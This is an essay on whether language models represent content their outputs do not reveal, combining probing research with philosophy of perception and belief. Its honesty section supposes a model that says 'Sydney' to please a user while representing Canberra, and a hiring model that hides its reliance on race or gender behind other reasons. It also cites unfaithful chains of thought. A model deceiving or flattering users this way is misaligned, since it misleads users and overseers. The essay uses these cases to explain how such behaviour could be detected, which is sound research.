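# Attributing representational content to AI systems beyond their output dispositions

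## What it means to represent something that is not said

A representation is an internal state of a system that stands for something and can be accurate or inaccurate about it. Psychologists and philosophers have long explained human and animal behaviour by attributing such states, and fluent language models have prompted many of them to ask whether AI systems have representations too. Part of that debate is about whether an AI system can represent something that its outputs do not reveal, and what evidence would justify saying that it does. Philosophers approach this question through theories of belief and perception, while machine-learning researchers measure what happens inside the network.

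Suppose a user asks a language model for the capital of Australia, and the model answers "Sydney". A researcher then feeds the model's internal computations to a small classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones, and the classifier ranks "Canberra" first. People make similar slips. *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (2025) includes a guide for labelling answers in a recall experiment, with a separate category for "intuitive" wrong capitals, such as Chicago for Illinois or Toronto for Canada. Someone who blurts out "Toronto" may know that the capital is Ottawa, and a second question will usually reveal this. With the model, the researcher also has the classifier's ranking, but it is unclear how far that ranking supports the claim that the model represents Canberra as the capital.

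### From text to activations to words

A language model is a neural network, a very large arrangement of simple numerical operations. Training sets its adjustable numbers, the weights. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes what happens when someone enters a text. The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network transforms each list further. The model uses the last token's list to compute a probability for every token that could come next. A separate step picks one token and adds it to the text, and the computation runs again.

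A network's activations are the numbers it computes during a run. They last only for that run, while the weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) therefore look for representations in the activations, which the model computes for a particular question.

The model produces a probability for each possible next token. A token is then chosen, often by a random draw, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. Because these probabilities depend only on the weights and the text so far, one can define a model's output dispositions precisely as what it would output, and with what probability, for each possible input. A researcher with access to the token probabilities can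 read these dispositions directly, though only one input at a time, whereas an observer has to infer a person's dispositions from scattered samples of behaviour.

The researcher's classifier is usually called a probe. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) sets out the standard scheme, in which the original network turns an input x into activations f(x) at some layer, and the probe, a separately trained model g, uses f(x) to predict some property z of the input. If the predictions are good, z is decodable from the activations, which carry information about z in the technical sense that knowing them reduces uncertainty about it.

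In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) built the kind of probe needed for the Canberra case. They added each candidate answer to the question, ran the model on the combined text, and used the probe to score the resulting activations for correctness. Ranking the answers by these scores shows how the model responds internally when it is given the word "Canberra", but doesn't directly show what happened in the run that ended in "Sydney".

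A probe may also succeed because of what it has learned itself, rather than what the network represents. Goldstein and Levinstein consider a network that has learned to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello, and a probe that reads the position of the pieces from its activations. The activations might record only the moves, and the probe might infer the position using rules it learned in its own training. Similarly, a probe that had learned the world's capitals could identify Canberra as Australia's capital from activations that recorded only the two names. Training the probe on other countries and testing it on Australia rules out this explanation, and Gekhman and colleagues require this kind of separation between training and test data. Even then, the network may not use the information that the probe reads.

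### Representation, content, belief and assertion

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions that together suffice for representation. An internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about both the city's streets and the ink that the printer had in stock. A driver uses only the information about the streets, so the map represents the streets but not the ink. Similarly, a decodable state that played no part in the model's behaviour regarding Australia's capital would fail these conditions.

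The content of a representation is what must be true for the representation to be accurate. The concepts involved do not determine this content on their own. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Likewise, activity associated with "Canberra", "Australia" and "government" is not enough to represent that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

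A state misrepresents when its content is false of the thing it is about. Some philosophers hold that a state can represent only if it could also misrepresent. Yetman does not include this condition, arguing that an inaccurate map can still get a driver where she is going. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, expect any good theory of content for neural networks to explain how error is possible, since a mere correlation cannot be wrong about anything. This requirement is useful in the Canberra case, where anyone who claims that the model represents the capital correctly should be able to describe how its internal states would differ if it represented the capital incorrectly.

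None of these accounts requires consciousness. Yetman's standard examples are states such as an animal's cognitive map, which need not be open to introspection, and Chalmers is willing to say that a thermostat represents the temperature. Coelho Mollo and Millière state that having internal states with content does not entail having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. Goldstein and Levinstein mention, but set aside, dissenting theories that derive representation from conscious experience. Anyone who holds such a theory would have to settle whether the model is conscious before deciding whether it represents anything.

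Belief is the state of taking something to be true. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that, for dispositionalists, believing something is having a suitable set of dispositions, which may include dispositions to behave, to form other mental states and, on some versions, to have conscious experiences. Other theories require an internal representation with the right content and causal role. On either view, a system can represent a proposition without believing it, for example by supposing it is true for the sake of argument or by having its truth as a goal.

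*Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out an argument that the internal states of language models might represent the world without ever being beliefs. Those states exist to help the model assign probabilities to the next token and are judged by how well they do that, so being false does not in itself make them defective, as it does a belief. Replying to a related argument, Herrmann and Levinstein say that a system's training goal does not determine how the system reaches it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in some domains. That reply makes it plausible that models track the truth, but it does not address what counts as a defect. Coelho Mollo and Millière can give a better answer, at least for chatbots. Developers train chatbots further to give accurate answers, and a state that survives this training does so partly because it helps the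 model get the facts right.

To assert something is to present it as true and as one's own view. Many outputs of a language model are not assertions. For example, a model that writes "Sydney" as the line of a confused character in a play has asserted nothing about Australia. Even when a model does seem to assert something, we often have little to check the assertion against. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a purely conversational model has no clear line between action and utterance. If a person claims that the ice is safe and then walks around the pond, her action reveals what she believes. But when a chatbot names Sydney as Australia's capital at noon and Canberra an hour later, we have only its two utterances and no separate action to show which of them reflects a belief.

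### Three readings of "beyond outputs"

The claim that a model represents something beyond its outputs is stronger or weaker depending on what "outputs" covers. The probabilities in the Canberra case below are made up.

On the weakest reading, the unsaid content only has to go beyond what the system actually said. Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.62 and "Canberra" 0.30, and happens to output "Sydney". Ten more draws would include "Canberra" at least once about 97 per cent of the time. Sampling repeatedly or reading the probabilities would reveal this without a probe. For much the same reason, Gekhman and colleagues judge what a model knows by comparing the scores it gives to all the plausible answers, rather than by a single answer.

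A stronger claim is that the system represents content it would not assert when asked. Suppose the model now gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.98 and "Canberra" 0.01 when asked for the capital of Australia, however the user words the question. But when asked how far the capital is from Sydney, it answers "about 250 kilometres" with a probability of 0.90. That is roughly the distance to Canberra, and it makes no sense if the capital is Sydney. The model's dispositions still contain evidence of the content, but the evidence is in its answer to a less direct question.

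How much this reading requires depends on what counts as asking the model. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026), which put 2,256 factual questions to four open models, reports that some wrong answers are near misses, where the model picks the right answer once it is shown the options. Gekhman and colleagues give a real example that looks much like the Canberra case. They asked Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its designation with a BMW engine. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. When the researchers had it judge candidate answers as true or false, "Volvo Buses" came out at 0.980, level with the wrong answer "BMW Group". Only the probe ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones. This was one example of a gap they measured over some 1,700 questions. Someone who had tried only the direct question would have overestimated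 how hard it was to get the answer from the model's outputs.

On the most ambitious reading, two systems with the same input-output function can differ in what they represent. Two models, A and B, might assign the same probabilities to the same continuations for every possible text input. Both give "Sydney" 0.98 after one prompt and "about 250 kilometres" 0.90 after another. A probe finds the Canberra ranking in A's activations but nothing like it in B, which might even be an immense table of stored answers. On this reading, A represents Canberra as the capital and B does not.

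### Why identical outputs make the claim hard to test

A and B give the same output for every input, so behavioural tests cannot tell them apart. If the Canberra state in A affects no possible output, then by Yetman's conditions it does not represent anything. If it does affect some output, its influence is already part of A's dispositions. B has the same dispositions without the state, so evidence that only A has it must come from inside the two systems, not from their outputs.

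In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) formalize this limit. For any claim about how a network works, they define D* as the information each trial of the best available experiment gives for distinguishing the actual mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false. If D* is zero, no number of trials can certify the claim. If it is positive, certifying the claim with an error rate of at most α takes at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average.

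Their clearest example is a pair of tiny networks. In one, signals loop back among four noisy units, and in the other they run down a chain. Integrated information, a measure of how far a system works as a whole, is 0.28 bits in the looped network and zero in the chain. The two networks behave identically for an experimenter who sets the input and reads the output after a fixed delay, so no number of such trials can distinguish them. But recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials.

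Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, reach a similar result for networks whose output is y = W₂W₁x. The weights W₁ turn the input x into a hidden layer, and the weights W₂ turn that layer into the output. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, can change the hidden layer but leaves every output the same, because the two changes cancel. Braun and colleagues used this freedom to choose weights that made the hidden patterns for a set of items trace the outline of an elephant, with no loss of performance on the task.

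Re-encoding by Q destroys no information, so a newly trained probe could still recover whatever the old one did. Other solutions in the same paper come closer to the case of A and B. Among networks that compute the same function, some have a hidden layer that carries task-irrelevant features of the input, which the output weights cancel out, while others have a hidden layer that drops those features. A probe could find an irrelevant feature in the first kind of network but not in the second. Since the feature doesn't affect any output, it is also a good example of information that can be decoded but that we have no reason to count as a representation.

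Both papers show that matching outputs do not rule out real internal differences, and that internal measurements can detect some of them. Neither shows that two systems with the same outputs can differ in content, since neither integrated information nor the shape of a hidden layer is content. Whether an internal difference amounts to a difference in content depends on one's theory of content. A and B cannot differ in content if behaviour alone fixes it, but they can if internal organisation contributes. Chalmers adds that on the most popular theories content depends partly on a system's environment, in which case even a complete description of the activations would not be enough to determine content.

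Trained networks also rarely match as exactly as A and B. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compares pairs of networks with different training histories after a long stretch of common training. The paired networks differed in accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point on average, but they disagreed on 2.74 per cent of individual predictions, and their internal representations remained measurably different. In real models, then, an internal difference will often come with some difference in output, and the practical question is usually whether a model represents more than it would assert.

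### Honesty, error and self-report

What a model represents affects how one should judge its false statements. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers define deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and scheming in terms of a model's beliefs and intentions. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers only "Sydney", the transcript is not enough to distinguish these from an honest mistake. If nothing in the model favours Canberra, the model is wrong, and better training data might help. If the model represents Canberra as the capital but random sampling produced "Sydney", the fault lies in how the software picks words. If the model takes Canberra to be the capital but answers "Sydney" because the user seemed to hope for it, the answer is insincere, and more geography in the training data would not fix that.

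Herrmann and Levinstein describe a case in which a company uses a language model to interview job applicants and recommend whom to hire, with reasons. The model might rely on race or gender while giving reasons that mention neither, and the company has no good way to tell without checking the model's internal states.

Asking the model to explain itself does not remove the difficulty. Chalmers cites evidence that chains of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, often misstate why the model answered as it did. If the model that said "Sydney" responds to a challenge by writing "I knew it was Canberra all along", that sentence is another output, and someone still has to compare it with what its activations represented when it first answered.

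## Arguments from perception that experience differs from belief and assertion

A model's claim that it knew the right answer all along is another output that someone has to check. People also report gaps between how something seems to them and what they believe. Such reports are common in perception, and anyone can reproduce them by looking at an optical illusion. Philosophers have used them to argue that having an experience differs from holding a belief or making an assertion.

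The standard example is the Müller-Lyer figure, which dates from 1889. It has two straight lines of equal length, one with short fins that fold back over it at each end, like arrowheads, and the other with fins that spread outwards. The line with the outward fins looks longer, and it still looks longer to a viewer who has measured both lines and knows they are equal, which makes the figure a known illusion.

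### The argument from known illusions

The argument has a modest conclusion and a stronger one. The modest one takes five steps.

1. To the viewer, the line with the outward fins looks longer than the other line.
2. An experience of this kind is accurate only if that line really is longer.
3. The viewer believes that the lines are equal, and says so when asked.
4. That belief and that statement are true only if the lines are equal.
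5. So the content of her experience is not the content of that belief or that statement.

Someone could accept all of this and still hold that the experience is a belief, but a different one from the belief in step 3. Ruling that out takes two more steps.

6. The viewer has no other belief to the effect that the line with the outward fins is longer.
7. So her experience is not a belief that the line is longer.

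Step 2 is more controversial than it looks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception*, the step does not follow from the fact that experiences mislead us. A car in the driveway can mislead you into thinking that your neighbour is home, but the car is neither accurate nor inaccurate. Many philosophers think that experiences, unlike the car, can be accurate or inaccurate. If a red fish looks blue to you, it is natural to say that your experience gets the fish's colour wrong.

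Charles Travis, among others, denies that experience has representational content of its own. Suppose you see Sid and Pia touch hands at dinner and take them to be having an affair. For Travis, the experience only presents two people touching hands, and any error is in what you take the scene to be. A known illusion in which equal lines look unequal is awkward for this view, because a viewer who has measured the lines no longer takes them to be unequal. Travis has to say either that she makes no error or that the error lies outside her considered view. If he is right about experience in general, it may still differ from belief, but it has no content of its own that the viewer could leave unsaid.

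### Experience as an inclination to believe

The stronger conclusion is a problem for belief theories of perception, which David Armstrong and George Pitcher defended in the 1960s and 1970s. In the simplest version, seeing a shiny red fish in front of you consists in acquiring, through your eyes, the belief that it is there. The experience then has the belief's content, so the theory doesn't need a separate account of how experiences come to be about anything.

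Armstrong did not think perceiving required conscious sensation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Perception* illustrates his view with a driver on a motorway late at night who has "switched off" but still acquires beliefs about the road through his eyes. Another example is people with blindsight, who report seeing nothing in part of their visual field yet can reliably identify shapes and objects there, though they describe themselves as guessing. If they do perceive the shapes, their guesses reveal something that their sincere reports of what they see leave out.

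Known illusions are a problem for the simplest version, because the viewer with the ruler does not seem to acquire the belief that one line is longer. Armstrong had already allowed for such cases in 1961, when he wrote that perceiving is sometimes only "the acquiring of an inclination to believe". On this view, the figure inclines the viewer to believe that the line with the outward fins is longer, but what she knows about the figure keeps her from believing it. She would have believed it if she had known nothing about the figure.

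The fallback view that experiences are dispositions to believe needs some repair. A deaf person whose friend tells her that there is music next door is disposed to believe it, but she has no experience of hearing the music. Supporters therefore have to add that the disposition must have a perceptual basis, such as one involving the sense organs. The view also implies that animals unable to form beliefs can't have experiences. Yet some simple animals might be unable to form beliefs and still have experiences, and a theory of perception shouldn't rule this out by definition.

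Kathrin Glüer instead identifies experiences with beliefs about how things look. The viewer believes that one line looks longer and that the lines are equal. These beliefs are consistent, so Glüer does not have to call the viewer irrational. But the objection about simple animals still applies and is arguably stronger, since a belief about how things look seems to require more sophistication than a belief about the things themselves.

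In their fallback position, Armstrong and Pitcher concede that the viewer's experience has a content that she neither believes nor asserts, but they explain that content by what she would believe, and presumably say, if she knew less about the figure. Someone who had tested her before she learned about the illusion would have heard her assert it. They therefore concede only that the content goes beyond what she says now, not that it goes beyond what she is disposed to say across all circumstances.

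### Quilty-Dunn's reply

In *Believing in Perceiving*, Quilty-Dunn disputes step 6 of the argument. He defends a theory, associated with the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, on which a perceptual experience combines a sensory state with a full belief. On this theory, the viewer believes that the line with the outward fins is longer while also believing that the lines are equal.

Quilty-Dunn needs to explain why the false belief survives and why it has so little effect on what the viewer says and does. He argues that it survives because perceptual beliefs form automatically. He imagines Leah, who is looking at a green square and comes to think that she is hallucinating. In his view, we should expect her belief in the square to last as long as the sensory state behind it. If the belief does not come from an inference, there is no obvious point at which her other beliefs could stop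 it from forming. Checking everything we see against all our other beliefs would also be too slow when we face a danger such as a tiger.

Quilty-Dunn answers the second question by proposing a separate mechanism of endorsement. To endorse a belief is to attribute it to oneself and become willing to assert and defend it. Leah endorses the belief that there is no square, so that belief governs her speech, and she answers "No" when asked whether there is one. Quilty-Dunn compares this with a person on the subway who notices herself edging away from someone of another race. She may become aware of the racist belief behind the movement and refuse to endorse it, but she still has it.

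He also suggests, more tentatively, that a mind may consist of partly isolated networks of beliefs. A belief in one network may not combine with a belief in another, even when both concern the same lines. That would explain how someone could hold contradictory beliefs without drawing absurd conclusions from them.

Quilty-Dunn argues that a state can be a belief even if it does this little, because what makes it a belief is what it is disposed to do, and other mental states can block a disposition without destroying it. Someone who wants a beer and believes there is one in the fridge may stay at her desk to finish a paper, but she still has the belief. In the same way, he says, the viewer's perceptual belief would play the normal role of a belief if she did not also endorse a contrary one.

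Quilty-Dunn's main opponents say that the conceptual part of experience is a "perceptual seeming", an attitude of its own kind and never a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Experience and Perceptual Justification* (2015) illustrates the idea with an expert birdwatcher and a novice looking at a northern bobwhite. Both have the same sensation of colours and shapes, but it seems only to the expert that a northern bobwhite is there.

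Philosophers who take experience to involve a seeming rather than a belief can agree that the viewer would act as if one line were longer if she knew nothing about the figure. In their account, the seeming would cause a belief, which would then lead her to act. Quilty-Dunn identifies this extra step as a difference between the two theories. If the state in experience is a belief, it can combine directly with other beliefs and desires, so believing something is an apple and wanting an apple leads straight to reaching for it. If the state is a seeming, the mind has to form a further representation first.

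His evidence that the state is a belief is suggestive but not decisive. He cites a 1993 study by Gilbert and colleagues in which people under mental load drew inferences from statements the experimenters had told them were false. The study used sentences, and he acknowledges that apparently nobody had run the equivalent test with perception. He proposes an experiment with the Kanizsa triangle, a figure in which notched discs make a viewer see a triangle that isn't drawn. He argues that if people who see the illusion are slower to judge "There is a triangle in front of me" false, they may be overcoming a persistent belief that there is one.

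He had not run this experiment when he wrote the paper. A delay would show that something interferes with the correct answer, but it would probably not decide the question, because a seeming could interfere with the viewer's answer just as a belief could. People are also slow to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in blue, and nobody concludes that they believe the ink is red.

If Quilty-Dunn is right, step 6 is false and the viewer's experience may be a belief. His reply doesn't affect the first five steps. Her experience still has a content that differs from what she would assert, and on his account she believes that content while sincerely denying it. His reply therefore defends the belief theory of perception, but it makes assertion a worse guide to what someone represents, because a person can fail to endorse some of her beliefs.

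### Dennett on seeming

Step 1 of the argument also assumes that a line's looking longer to someone is something beyond her judgment about it. Dennett denies this in his 1991 book *Consciousness Explained* and in replies to its critics, where he argues that there is no "real seeming" beyond judging. On his view, when something seems pink to you, you judge that it is pink, and there is no further inner appearance for the judgment to be about.

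Dennett's reason is that anyone who believes in such appearances has to distinguish what seems so to the person from what merely registers in her retina or in some unconscious process. He thinks this distinction forces people to imagine a special medium in the brain that makes a content conscious when it enters. He sees no sign of one. He compares consciousness to fame, which does not start at a precise moment and consists in having lasting effects on many people. Similarly, he thinks a conscious content is one that outlasts its competitors and has wide effects on memory and behaviour.

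If "judging" has its usual meaning, the Müller-Lyer illusion refutes Dennett's view, since a viewer who knows the illusion judges that the lines are equal even though one looks longer. Sydney Shoemaker and Michael Tye pointed out that this meaning causes trouble for his view. Dennett accepted the point and said that he had been using the word loosely. By "judgments" he meant states with content that the person need not endorse, many of which compete for something like endorsement. In the Müller-Lyer case, a state with the content that one line is longer would lose that competition but still have some effects.

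Dennett has a similar account of why babies look cute. He thinks big eyes and a short snout trigger nurturing behaviour, such as cooing, and that when we find a baby cute, we are noticing our tendency to react in these ways. We do not first detect an inner quality of cuteness and then react to it. Similarly, for the line to look longer to a viewer would be for her to have a set of tendencies, such as being tempted to call it longer and making it too short when she tries to match it to the other line by eye.

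Carman (2007), in *Dennett on seeming*, objects that Dennett implausibly reduces sensory appearance to cognitive judgment. Dennett relies on what people say about their experience, especially how unsure or mistaken they can be about its details. Carman thinks such testimony shows only that small-scale appearances are indeterminate, so our concepts don't fit them neatly. Something at the edge of your vision can look some way to you even if it is hard to say exactly how, and its looking that way need not be a judgment.

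Carman's objection persuasively challenges the claim that uncertain reports count against appearances. It does less to show that appearances are more than the unendorsed judgments in Dennett's revised account. In the Müller-Lyer case, Carman and Dennett can both say that a content persists even though the viewer rejects it. They disagree about whether that content belongs to a distinctively sensory state, and the viewer's rejection of it does not settle the disagreement.

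### Content finer than concepts

Experience may differ from belief even when there is no illusion. Someone looking at a painted wall might say, and believe, that it is blue. Her statement would be true of many shades, but the wall looks one particular shade to her, and her experience would be inaccurate if the wall were noticeably lighter. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans asked whether we have as many colour concepts as there are shades we can tell apart. If we don't, experience can represent differences we have no concepts for.

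A state has nonconceptual content if someone can be in that state without having the concepts needed to specify what it represents. In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), Christopher Peacocke proposed that one kind of nonconceptual content is a way of filling out the space around the perceiver. One specifies it by saying, for each direction and distance from her, whether there is a surface there and, if so, what its colour, orientation and other features are. The experience is accurate if the space around her really is like that. She can have an experience with this content without having any concept of an angle or a distance.

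Content of this kind need not be structured like a sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares experience to a map or a picture, which can be accurate or inaccurate without being true or false. A picture of a wall can show its exact shade without having any part that corresponds to the words "the wall is blue". If experiences are like pictures, they differ from beliefs in form as well as in detail.

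John McDowell replied that we have more colour concepts than our vocabulary suggests. Someone looking at a wall can think of its colour as "that shade", and this concept is exactly as fine-grained as her experience. Critics answer that she should be able to use a concept again once the colour is out of sight. People can tell two similar paint samples apart when they hold them side by side, but if they see only one of them a minute later, they often cannot say which it is. If "that shade" works only while she is looking, it may just be a way of pointing at the experience.

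There is also evidence that concepts affect how some things look. A viewer who sees the duck-rabbit drawing as a duck can think of a rabbit and see the same marks differently. But this does not show that those experiences represent only what the viewer's concepts capture. Whether viewers see a duck or a rabbit, they still see the exact curve of each line and probably couldn't describe it.

The waterfall illusion also challenges the view that experiences are beliefs. After a person watches a waterfall for a while, a stationary object appears to her to move and yet to stay in place relative to its background. Her experience seems to have contradictory contents. A belief theorist can attribute to her either one plainly contradictory belief or two conflicting perceptual beliefs. Quilty-Dunn's separate networks help less here than with the Müller-Lyer lines, because both contents come from the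 same glance at the same object.

People often leave fine-grained content unsaid because their words are too coarse, but it can still show up in their behaviour. A person who can only describe a shade as "blue" may still pick the matching sample out of fifty, so a researcher can test what she represents by asking her to do that.

### Sperling's letters and Block's inference

Some philosophers think that experience also contains more than a person could report at once, even when she has words for all of it. Fred Dretske and Dennett disagreed about this in the case of the rich detail of an ordinary scene (Dennett 1994, *Get Real*). Dennett holds that the detail is in the world and available whenever we look, but does not enter our minds. Dretske objected that our experience of the detail stops when we close our eyes, so the detail cannot only have been in the world. Dennett replied that this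 assumes an experience of rich detail must itself be richly detailed. Vision has gaps, its resolution falls sharply away from the centre, and the brain does not keep a record of each moment to compare with the next.

An experiment that George Sperling reported in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations* (1960) became central to this debate. He showed people arrays of letters for 50 milliseconds. One version had twelve letters in three rows of four. When he asked people to report all the letters, they managed four or five on average, although they often said they had seen more than they could report.

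Sperling then asked people to report only one row. Just after the letters disappeared, a high, medium or low tone indicated the top, middle or bottom row. People reported about 76 per cent of the letters in that row. They could not know in advance which row the tone would indicate, so Sperling inferred that about the same proportion of every row, or about nine of the 12 letters in all, had been available when the tone sounded. When he delayed the tone by a second, the advantage over listing the whole display almost disappeared. People had briefly retained about twice as many letters as they could list, and had lost most of the rest while reporting.

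Ned Block argues, most concisely in *Perceptual Consciousness Overflows Cognitive Access* (2011), that experience holds more than people can report. In the experiments he discusses, people briefly see a grid of letters and are then cued to report one row. They say that they saw all or nearly all of the letters, and their reports of the cued row show that detailed information about most of the letters was present. But the system that holds items ready for report and reasoning has room for only about four. Block concludes that the best explanation is that people consciously experienced most of the letters in detail, but only some of that detail reached this system.

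Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett, in *Consciousness Cannot Be Separated from Function* (2011), reject the inference from retained information to experience. They suggest that people may see a few letters clearly, have a general impression that there are letters elsewhere, and keep the details of the others unconsciously until a tone directs attention to them. A study by Vincent de Gardelle, Jérôme Sackur and Sid Kouider (2009) supports this reading. When they put made-up letter-like shapes in the rows they did not ask about, people still felt they had seen only letters. The feeling of having seen every letter is therefore weaker evidence of detailed experience than Block's argument needs.

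Cohen and Dennett also object to the idea of experience that nothing can access. They imagine a surgeon who isolates the colour-processing areas of a patient's brain from the areas that support report, memory and decision. The isolated areas respond normally to a red apple, but the patient denies seeing any colour. Cohen and Dennett argue that no experiment could confirm that a conscious experience of red continues in the isolated areas, because every test of experience relies at some point on what the person can report or do.

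One possible answer is that scientists often extend a theory from cases they can check to cases they cannot. If a certain brain activity accompanies every experience that people report, it might be reasonable to infer an experience when the same activity occurs without a report. The strength of this inference depends on whether the unreported cases are otherwise similar. The isolated areas in Cohen and Dennett's patient differ from normal ones in exactly the connections that may matter. Researchers face a related problem when they calibrate a probe on answers a model gives openly and then apply it to answers the model does not give.

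Ian Phillips makes a different objection in *Perception and Iconic Memory* (2011). Block's inference assumes that the tone affects only which part of her experience a person reports, not the experience itself. But an event can affect how we experience something that happened just before it, as when a second flash alters whether or how a person sees an earlier one. In Sperling's experiment, the tone might come early enough to influence which letters a person experiences in detail. Someone who hears the high tone would then experience the top row clearly, but she would not clearly experience all three rows on any trial.

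Phillips's explanation is plausible for a tone that follows the letters within a few tenths of a second. It is harder to apply to an experiment by Rogier Landman, Henk Spekreijse and Victor Lamme (2003), in which a cue given more than a second after a display of rectangles disappeared still improved people's memory of it. But people given those later cues could be retrieving details they had stored unconsciously, as Cohen and Dennett suggest.

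None of these critics disputes that people briefly retained more letters than they could list. That finding is enough to show that a person can represent something she does not say, whether or not she consciously experienced the extra letters. But this is a limited kind of unsaid content, because she could have reported most of any row if the tone had picked it out, just not all the rows at once.

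### Viewers who would give the same reports

Together, these cases make a good argument that a person can represent content she would not assert when asked directly. The evidence in each case still comes from something she says or does. The viewer of the Müller-Lyer figure says the lines are equal, but adds that one looks longer. People in Sperling's experiment report the row the tone picks out. Even the proposed test of Quilty-Dunn's theory would measure how long people take to answer.

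Wilfrid Sellars questioned how much we can learn from someone's saying "it looks longer". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that someone who says "X looks green to me" rather than "X is green" is holding back from endorsing the simpler claim. She may not be describing an inner experience at all. But the Müller-Lyer viewer already believes the lines are equal and still says that one looks longer, so Sellars still needs an account of the claim she keeps declining to endorse. An AI model may also have learned the words from descriptions of the illusion, a possibility that researchers who show such figures to models have to rule out.

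Philosophers who argue that two people could have different experiences while being disposed to say and do exactly the same things usually appeal to colour inversion, since a known illusion does not show this. Shoemaker imagines a surgeon who swaps two narrow ranges of shades in a woman's colour experience. She would notice, because she would see sharp boundaries between shades that used to blend. Suppose the surgeon repeats the operation until every colour has been swapped, and the woman learns to apply the usual colour names again. Shoemaker thinks her reactions could then be the same as before the first operation, although her colour experience would be inverted.

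Dennett replies that colour words are only a small part of how people react to colours. Crimson may remind the patient of Harvard. If crimson things no longer do so after the operations, her dispositions have changed, so the case is not the one Shoemaker needs. If the surgeon restores these associations too, Dennett asks what grounds anyone could have for saying that her experience is still inverted. Even she could not tell whether the earlier switches had reversed themselves. He accepts the principle that two organisms exactly alike in behaviour must be exactly alike psychologically.

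Shoemaker can answer that a difference might exist even if nobody could detect it from the outside or by introspection. That would be a difference in what the experience is like, and showing that it is also a difference in what the experience represents would take a further argument. Before and after the operations, both women would call a ripe tomato red and reach for it when asked for something red. Whether their experiences could still have different contents depends on what gives an internal state its content.

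## Theories of belief and representation, and what each counts as content

A probe might read "Canberra" from a model's activations whenever someone asks about Australia's capital, even if the state it reads never affects any of the model's answers. Whether the model believes that Canberra is the capital depends on what a belief is. Dispositionalists say that a belief is a pattern in how someone acts, reacts and thinks. Interpretationists say that people have whatever beliefs make the best sense of their behaviour. Representationalists say that a belief is an internal state with a particular content and causal role, so they must also explain what gives the state that content.

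### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) is the classic statement of dispositionalism. On his account, believing that the ice on a pond is thin consists in being prone to say so without hesitating, object when others deny it, draw conclusions from it, skate warily, warn other skaters and imagine accidents. He denied that the belief is a further inner state behind these dispositions.

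Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, defends a more liberal version. In his example, the dispositions of someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous include dispositions to behave in certain ways (refusing to wear them), to have certain conscious experiences (revulsion at the sight of them) and to enter other cognitive states (a lower opinion of the taste of a friend who wears them). These dispositions hold only when other things are equal, so the believer may keep quiet in front of a friend who is proud of a new pair. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. Being an extravert consists in having an outgoing pattern of dispositions, whatever causes it in the brain, so anyone with the same pattern would be just as extraverted.

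A dispositionalist who considers only behaviour will say that a state that never affects an answer is neither a belief nor part of one. Schwitzgebel could make an exception if the state led to conscious experiences, such as surprise at reading that Sydney is the capital of Australia. But he expects researchers to disagree for a long time about whether AI systems are conscious, so he proposes a concept, "belief*", that leaves consciousness out. A language model believes* a proposition if it would consistently affirm it when asked, often say it when relevant to another question, and rarely deny it or claim not to know. The model should also draw the obvious conclusions from the proposition, and all these dispositions should be fairly stable unless the model is given contrary evidence.

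The model that says Australia's capital is Sydney but places the capital about 250 kilometres from Sydney fails the first of these conditions for believing* that the capital is Canberra, though it partly meets the second. Schwitzgebel treats mixed patterns as in-between cases. He found a real one in March 2025, when he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, worked out that the element must have atomic number 27, called it iron again, then listed cobalt as number 27 and settled on cobalt. For a dispositionalist, there need not be a hidden fact about which element the model really believed it was.

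### Belief as the best interpretation

Interpretationists start from the idea that we attribute beliefs to explain behaviour. Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who has to work out what a stranger believes and what her words mean at the same time. The interpreter can only get started by assuming that the stranger is mostly right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. Dennett describes a similar method, the "intentional stance", in which one works out which beliefs and desires a system ought to have, given its situation and purposes, and predicts that it will act rationally on them. On his view, if the predictions are reliable, the system has those beliefs and desires.

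An interpretationist attributes beliefs and desires together. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for the actions to promote them. An interpretationist can therefore attribute a belief that a model doesn't state. Suppose a model says Australia's capital is Sydney only to users who seem to hope for that answer, but gives distances and travel advice for the capital that fit Canberra. An interpretationist might explain this pattern by saying that the model believes the capital is Canberra and wants to please the user.

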